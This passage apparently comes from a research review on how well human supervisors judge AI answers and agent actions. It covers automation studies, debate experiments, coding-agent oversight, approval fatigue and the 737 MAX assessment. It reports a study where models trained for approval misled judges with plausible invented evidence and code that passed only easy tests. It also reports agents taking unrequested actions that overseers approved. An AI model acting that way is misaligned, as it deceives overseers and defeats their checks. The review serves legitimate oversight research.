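A supervisor who labels recordings at a desk would avoid some of the pilots' difficulty. The pilots had seconds to respond while keeping an aircraft flying. A labeller can pause, replay what led up to a strange state and look things up. They may also know they are looking at a failure, which removes some of the surprise. The pilots who labelled drone flights through the forest did better with slower replay.

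But more time does not supply missing knowledge. The pilots in the cargo scenario still got the cause wrong after landing, and chess experts with unlimited time missed the shorter win. A labeller also lacks the feedback on outcomes that a pilot gets from the aircraft. None of these simulator experiments had pilots judge recordings of unfamiliar emergencies without time pressure, which would be closer to what a labeller does.

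Surprise is also hard to separate from unfamiliarity, partly because researchers use unfamiliar events to cause surprise. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, for example, the scenarios meant to cause surprise used events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain immediately. The 2017 stall experiment avoids this problem by keeping the event the same, but it measures only the effect of surprise. No experiment here tests unfamiliarity without surprise by telling pilots in advance about an emergency they have never practised.

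The samples are also small, so the studies establish the direction of the effect much better than its size. A result of 6 out of 20 pilots is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation can make a familiar task unfamiliar by taking away the practice. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants and flight decks, where a machine runs the process and a person takes over when it fails. Manual skills fade without use, so a once experienced operator may have become inexperienced after years of watching the machine. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

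Knowledge also fades. Bainbridge held that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She feared that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. People who take over suddenly also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

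She also saw attention as a problem. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can help with this, but it can't restore lost skill. Checking the machine's decisions is harder still if designers installed it because it decides better than people do. The operator can then judge only whether a decision seems acceptable, using the same judgement the designers thought inadequate.

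Her paper uses examples rather than an experiment to support its argument, but it applies directly to learners that ask for help only when they are in difficulty. As such a learner improves, its supervisor gets less practice and a higher share of strange questions. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) similarly expect better automation in aviation to make the remaining surprises rarer and more unlike one another. They add that modern aircraft have too many possible states for checklists to cover.

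Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies and give operators practice at solving problems using what is known about the system. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when no instruction applies. In her view, the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

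## Experiments with people judging AI answers they could not produce

Bainbridge's operators had to check the decisions of a machine that decided better than they did. Many people who rate or approve the work of AI models are now in the same position, and researchers have begun to measure how well they judge it. In each experiment, the researchers choose questions whose answers they know, show them to people who don't know the answers, and score those people's verdicts. Some judges also get help, such as a model they can question or a debate between two models.

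The judge's disadvantage differs from study to study. In some experiments, the judges can't see the text that a question is about. In others, they can see it but have only a few minutes. In a third kind, they have plenty of time but no training in the subject. Only a lack of training counts as unfamiliarity, so a result from one kind of study may not hold for the others.

A judge's accuracy alone can also mislead. If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who approves everything scores 75%. Those approvals would be useless as training labels, because right and wrong answers would get the same label. The rate at which judges accept wrong answers is more informative.

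### Science questions outside one's field

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to look up. Skilled people from outside the relevant field, who had unrestricted web access and averaged over half an hour per question, got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%.

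If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, those scores would mean that the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. This estimate is crude, since people can also rule out options, but it suggests that half an hour of searching helped the outsiders very little. The right answer was always among the options, so their difficulty was in recognising it.

The specialists' 65% is a problem for anyone who scores judges against an answer key. The official answers came from other specialists, so about a third of the time two people trained in the same field disagreed. Agreement rises to 74% if one leaves out cases in which the specialists later identified a mistake, but a quarter of the answers are still in dispute, and some of the official ones may be wrong. A developer who pays one specialist to label questions this hard should expect many wrong labels,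 even within the specialist's own field.

AI researchers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Its answer key is more trustworthy, but the subset can't be used to measure how much expertise helps, because selecting questions this way guarantees a large gap between specialists and outsiders. GPT-4 scored 39% on the subset when GPQA came out, and later models have done much better. So an outsider checking a current model's answers to these questions probably knows far less about them than the model does.

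### A model trained to win approval

The wrong options in GPQA did not come from a model trained to be convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how human judgement changes when a model has been trained for approval. The study used two small language models, one of which answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, while the other wrote short programs to solve set problems.

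Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after the training but weren't told which were which.

Automated scoring replaced human judges during training. For the reading task, the scores came from a reward model trained on earlier human ratings. For programming, Wen and colleagues first watched students check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. They then rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest tests in the collection.

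| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increase was 24.1 points in the first reading version and 18.3 points in programming. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

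Laziness doesn't explain this, since the reading judges used their full three minutes both times, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Yet it passed every test the judge thought of, while the untrained model's programs often failed the first test a judge tried.

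The judges' experience also became less useful, even though the task was still familiar, because they had been relying on cues that stopped working. Students often began by looking for common slips, such as code that read past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, but its programs were about as likely to be wrong as before. Its code was also more tangled, which made errors harder to find by reading. On the reading task, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often and its invented evidence sounded more plausible.

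These errors are systematic, because they lean towards approval and the error rate rose after the training for 71% of the judges in the first reading version and 90% in programming. Majority voting could magnify the change. If 25 people each had an independent 41% chance of accepting a given wrong answer, a majority would accept it about 18% of the time. If each had a 65% chance, a majority would accept it about 94% of the time. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the actual change would be smaller.

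### Problems with the training setup

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Because that model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, the model could learn little except how to sound right. For the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

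Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one version of the reading task, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounted for much of the gain. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check long texts either.

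The new experiment had no human judges and did not cover programming, so it does not challenge the finding that people with a few minutes per answer accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. But it undermines the claim that standard training from human feedback has this effect, at least at anything close to this size. A control in the original study is consistent with this reading: when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

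### Two advisers instead of one

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to help judges who can't check an answer themselves. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a person decides which answer is right. It should work if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

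In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most of them from the New York University debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not, and the debaters could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, where dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

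When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at lying, and judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). A model that argued more skilfully for wrong answers might have lowered the consultancy score, as the human consultants did.

Most of the judges' mistakes had little to do with unfamiliar subject matter. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. The judges also learned the right answer after each session and could adjust, an advantage most supervisors lack. Someone who supervises a model on an open scientific question, for example, gets no such feedback.

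Two newer experiments use AI debaters and questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and had each person judge only one. In both studies, people chose an answer before and after hearing arguments.

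| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the 2026 study is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group happened to start well below chance and ended only modestly above it, at 57.6%. The percentages correspond to about 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The debates probably corrected some misconceptions, but verdicts that are right 58% of the time make poor training labels.

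Combining the judges' verdicts helped because the debate had already brought the average judge's accuracy above 50%. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case with each other after the debate added almost nothing. The AI models that served as judges, all weaker than the debaters, mostly gained little from debates, and some became less accurate.

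Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better than Kahneman and Klein's argument suggests. People who judged a debate on its own topic were right 61.3% of the time. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 kept only about 28% of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy. Letting judges abstain when they were unsure would have removed many errors, but about a quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong.

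A single adviser can mislead many judges when it is wrong. In 140 of the Covid-19 sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer faced an adviser arguing for the wrong one, and only 49.3% of those judges kept their answer. In another 83 sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and 74.7% of the judges switched. Advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but because more of these judges had started out right, about 71 verdicts went from right to wrong and about 62 went from wrong to right.

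Prior beliefs also affected the result. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among people with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate raised accuracy in both groups by about seven points. On this subject, starting with the more accurate general view did not protect people from bad advice on specific claims.

### Help from a model that is usually right

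In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is more realistic than an adviser that is wrong half the time, which nobody would deploy.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right unaided and 71% after a conversation with GPT-3.5. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting them.

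Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. Their final accuracy was not significantly different from that of the others (73% versus 69%), but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. This matters more than the overall score if the purpose of supervision is to catch errors. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer even though the model had given a wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These people judged an unfamiliar subject without learning much about it. But this method works only when the model contradicts itself, and the trained model in the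 2024 reading experiment did so less often than the untrained one.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions in the same fields, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They all saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and the group without it 74%.

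For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged that at least one of the points suggested in the lists was likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. But often fewer than half of the points were likely to help, and the person had no way of knowing which. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Much of their searching seems to have reinforced their belief in what they had already read.

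In an earlier and more encouraging experiment, from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked with the model for longer did worse. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That improves scores as long as people know things the model doesn't, which is becoming less common.

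People also tend to follow a model on the questions where it most needs correcting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. A system that hands over to a person when its confidence is low, as some of the robots did, would hand over these questions. Showing people the model's suggestions raised their accuracy where the model was right but did not meaningfully raise it where the model was wrong. People adopted 77% of the right suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer.

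A model can also help a judge by writing a critique that lists the flaws in an answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. A judge could therefore do better or worse as models grow, depending on which of the two changes faster. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI assistance for judges, unlike that of Saunders and colleagues, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. GPT-4's lists of points to check, a similar kind of help, made no difference on the legal, medical and Lojban questions.

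### Cases unlike the model's training data

The judges in these experiments mostly knew less than their advisers. But one argument for keeping people involved is that a person may still handle a case well when it is unlike anything in the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* with three prediction tasks. In two, participants used a few facts about a defendant to predict whether that person would break the terms of their release or reoffend. In the third, they picked someone's profession from a short biography.

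Researchers trained simple statistical models on defendants aged about 25 and over, and on longer biographies. They then tested both the models and people recruited online on similar cases and on the younger defendants and shorter biographies they had left out of the training data.

| Task | People, cases like the training data | People, cases unlike it | Model, cases like the training data | Model, cases unlike it |
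|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

On cases unlike the models' training data, the models lost between 7 and 13 points, while people lost about 5 points on the two tasks with defendants and gained about 5 on the biographies. On the defendant tasks, people's smaller loss only brought them level with a model that was not much better than a coin toss.

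The young defendants were new to the models, but participants were no less familiar with them than with older defendants, since most people have never made predictions about either group. Unfamiliarity therefore probably didn't cause the participants' drop in accuracy. Young defendants may just be harder to predict from seven facts. The experiment is good evidence that people don't always do well where a model does badly, but it doesn't measure how well people judge cases outside their own experience.

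People with the model's help did not do significantly better than the model alone on any of the three tasks, even on cases unlike its training data. But on the task about release terms, they followed the model's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young, so they may have noticed some of its mistakes. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. On the two tasks with defendants, people found this more useful than a fixed explanation, but it didn't make them more accurate. It also made them more likely to name characteristics such as age, race or sex as important to their decisions.

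Those models were simple and predated chatbots, but later work has found similar difficulties. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, described by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the people were worse. As models improve, they will be better than people at more tasks.

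Developers could use past results to decide how much weight to give the person's judgement and how much to give the model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether such weights carry over to a new topic by fitting them on all topics but one and applying them to the one left out. Accuracy fell on some topics but not others, and on forecasting questions about closing prices, weights from the other topics did better than weights fitted on that topic. The relationship between human and model judgements changed from topic to topic in ways that were hard to predict. A developer who knows when to overrule the model on familiar topics would therefore have to measure this relationship again on a new one, which requires cases with known answers.

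## Studies of people supervising software agents

A person supervising a software agent has to give many verdicts during one task, whereas a judge in the experiments on AI answers gave one per question. The agent pursues a goal, such as fixing a bug or comparing ticket prices, by editing files, running commands or clicking through websites. The person can watch the steps, allow or refuse individual actions when the agent asks permission, and accept or reject the finished work. Each of these decisions is a label, and the state is everything the agent has done so far, much of which the supervisor has never looked at.

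Inattention and unfamiliarity are easy to confuse because they produce the same label. A developer may know that a command deletes a database and still approve it because it is the sixtieth request of the afternoon, which is a failure of vigilance. Another developer may read the same command with full attention and not know what it does. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes instead of checking it, can affect both.

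### How developers review an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small jobs.

Some of the developers prepared extensively before the agent started, writing instruction files, agreeing a plan with it and splitting large jobs into pieces. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking at the end, using shortcuts. Several judged the result by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the material was new to them, some trusted the agent without checking.

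The last shortcut is the most direct evidence on unfamiliarity in any of these studies. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when they didn't know a software library. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said: "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This developer had read every line, but no one can learn what a mistake in Go looks like just by reading the code carefully. Both developers could have abstained or asked a colleague, but they approved the code. The interviews don't show how often such approvals are wrong, and the Go feature apparently worked.

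One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. But two models trained on much the same text may share a misconception.

Developers sometimes chose to check an agent's work lightly. One approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know what it did, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Skipping a check on a throwaway demo doesn't imply carelessness or ignorance, but over the years skipping checks may erode some of a developer's skill, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

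### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors get through, which interviews can't do. Its 36 participants, who knew at least basic Python, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

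Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5. In the hardest task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping class times in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes. One person in 12 caught this, and average confidence was 4.1. Of the people who handed in defective code, 79% rated their confidence at 4 or 5, so a rule that kept only confident labels would have kept most of the wrong ones.

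Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. Among the 16 who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the rating averaged 0.9 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only relative to a person's own usual level, since some people rate all their checking as thorough.

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each person did, and their counts cover all 43 misses.

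| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the code added up gym members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero, but the participant had to think of that test.

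Lack of effort plausibly explains the six people who ran only the required tests. The 14 misses in the last three rows look more like a lack of skill, because those participants were working on the right kind of question. The 23 in the second row could be either, since someone who asks the agent to "check the code" may want to finish quickly or may not know what else to try.

Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The groups may also differ in ability or patience, not just practice. The comparison doesn't show what happens to a good programmer's judgement when the work becomes unfamiliar.

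Another result suggests that attention affected whether participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Their knowledge of Python could not have changed that much in one task, so the failure had probably put them on guard and a single success relaxed them again. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

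Feedback on outcomes may also have helped. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 91% did both times), but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice alone might explain the improvement, since everyone got the feedback.

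### Clearer records of what the agent did

Supervisors may also miss errors because the record of the agent's work is too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tried to fix this in three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

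In the first study, people ran the agent on everyday tasks. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

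None of this requires expertise, since most people know how ticket prices work. The people who overlooked the estimate had to find it among many steps, but the person who saw the wrong website had all the information they needed and still did not object.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished tasks. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each type of summary was used with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is much like judging code by its plan, since a sensible list of steps doesn't show whether the agent carried them out properly.

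For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each person judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
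| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that both were correct answers that participants no longer rejected by mistake. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The interface therefore helped them find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With 12 participants, the differences in time and confidence are uncertain as well.

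The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence because its ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as done still got a green tick. People also couldn't easily check what the agent had failed to look at. One participant said they could verify particular facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Paying more attention would not have solved that problem, because people lacked the information they needed.

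### When a supervisor stops the task

Supervising an agent can also protect people from errors they would make themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites with 16 manipulative designs, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of an agent doing the other eight. As supervisors, people avoided the manipulation more often for ten of the designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. They avoided the ticked box 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising.

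Yet people reported noticing slightly fewer manipulations when they supervised, because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. They often avoided the manipulations by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is encouraging for unfamiliar situations, because a supervisor who does it can give a good label without understanding what is wrong. But participants lost nothing by stopping, and someone who needs the work done will be more reluctant to stop. The agent, OpenAI's Operator, also helped. In the researchers' earlier tests, it had paused to ask for confirmation on several of these sites, including the one with the ticked box.

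### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of how people respond. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though no dangerous command ever ran.

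The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fall is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they pile up. Testers are unlikely to have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like within one session. But if the command's position was not random, some of the fall could come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly get through more requests.

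About 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session, so fatigue during the session can't explain those approvals. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work, not cared what happened in a test environment, or not understood the command. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous but does not report asking testers afterwards whether they recognised the danger, so nobody can say how many of the 910 approvals came from inattention rather than ignorance.

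Anthropic, which sponsored the test, also had a reason to show that human review works badly, because it was justifying a decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer with a live customer database might well do better than 13.6%.

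Anthropic also reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests, compared with 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for permission requests at 93%. A high approval rate does not in itself show carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The lower rejection rate for commands suggests that people may review them less carefully than plans, but plans are also easier to read, and people can reject a plan simply because they want something else. The figures do show that users are willing to reject what an agent proposes.

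Approval requests sometimes leave out information the supervisor needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains, so even an alert, experienced supervisor would have to open the script to judge the request.

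Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not significantly different. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports, and a developer who knows that agents can leak passwords may not recognise a command that does it, but ignorance of the danger can't fully explain why developers approve actions without close review.

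*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a way to ask supervisors for approval less often. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group that set them blocked a smaller share of the seven unrequested actions, with a difference of 20 percentage points.

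The people with rules had mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. Eighteen requests is far fewer than 50, so fatigue was probably mild, and the actions involved everyday matters such as email and purchases. Some people may have been happy with the extra action. Fewer interruptions did not by themselves make people scrutinize the requests more closely.

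These habits affect training as well as safety, because developers who train a system on logs of past approvals treat every click as a label. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the task's importance, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Errors from fatigue are nearly all mistaken approvals, so they would not cancel out in a larger log.

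### An experiment that would isolate unfamiliarity

None of these studies compares how the same person supervises familiar and unfamiliar work. An experiment could do this with programming languages. Half the participants would know Python well and have no experience of Go, and the other half would be the reverse. An agent would present matching programs in both languages, some with the same defect. Each program would be in a familiar language for half the participants and an unfamiliar one for the rest, so differences in difficulty between programs would cancel out.

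The experiment would also vary attention. Participants would see some programs in a long stream of routine approvals. They would see others singly, with a warning that there might be a defect and as much time as they wanted. Everyone would get the same tools and the same explanations from the agent, so that missing information and persuasive wording could not account for the differences. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of defects caught:

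| | In a stream of routine approvals | Singly, with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar language | 40% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar language | 15% | 50% |

Here, unfamiliarity lowers the rate from 90% to 50% when people are alert, and routine lowers it from 90% to 40% when they know the language. Anthropic's test measured only the routine condition and did not separate testers by how well they knew the commands, so its 13.6% combines the two cells on the left.

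Some of the programs would have to be correct, because a person who rejects everything catches every defect. Participants should also be able to answer "I don't know", which would show whether they abstain when they lack the knowledge or approve the work anyway, as the developer with the unknown library did. Researchers could add languages increasingly different from the one each person knows to find out how quickly judgement gets worse with distance.

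The two causes may also interact. When busy supervisors meet unfamiliar code, they might slow down because it looks strange, which would partly protect against inattention. But they might instead give up on checking it because they wouldn't know what to look for, which would make the inattention worse.

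## Incidents and records from deployed systems that rely on human answers

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had set off an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise this kind of fault and correct it at once, and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had accepted this assumption. DAgger makes much the same assumption about its supervisor. Investigators later published how Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots.

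### How Boeing tested its assumption about pilots

The system, called MCAS, compensated for new engines that tended to push the nose up in some conditions. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail that sets the aircraft's trim. MCAS could act only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor still indicated a steep angle. A second pair of switches, the cutout switches, disconnected the electric trim.

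The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed MCAS. Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise these signs, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how much protection the design must include.

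Boeing's simulator tests left out the cause of the fault. In a real aircraft, the false reading that triggers MCAS also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagree. The pilots Boeing tested therefore faced the fault in its simplest form, which is the kind of emergency that airline pilots handled best in the simulator experiments on surprise.

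Three crews are known to have met the real fault, two of them on the same Lion Air aircraft.

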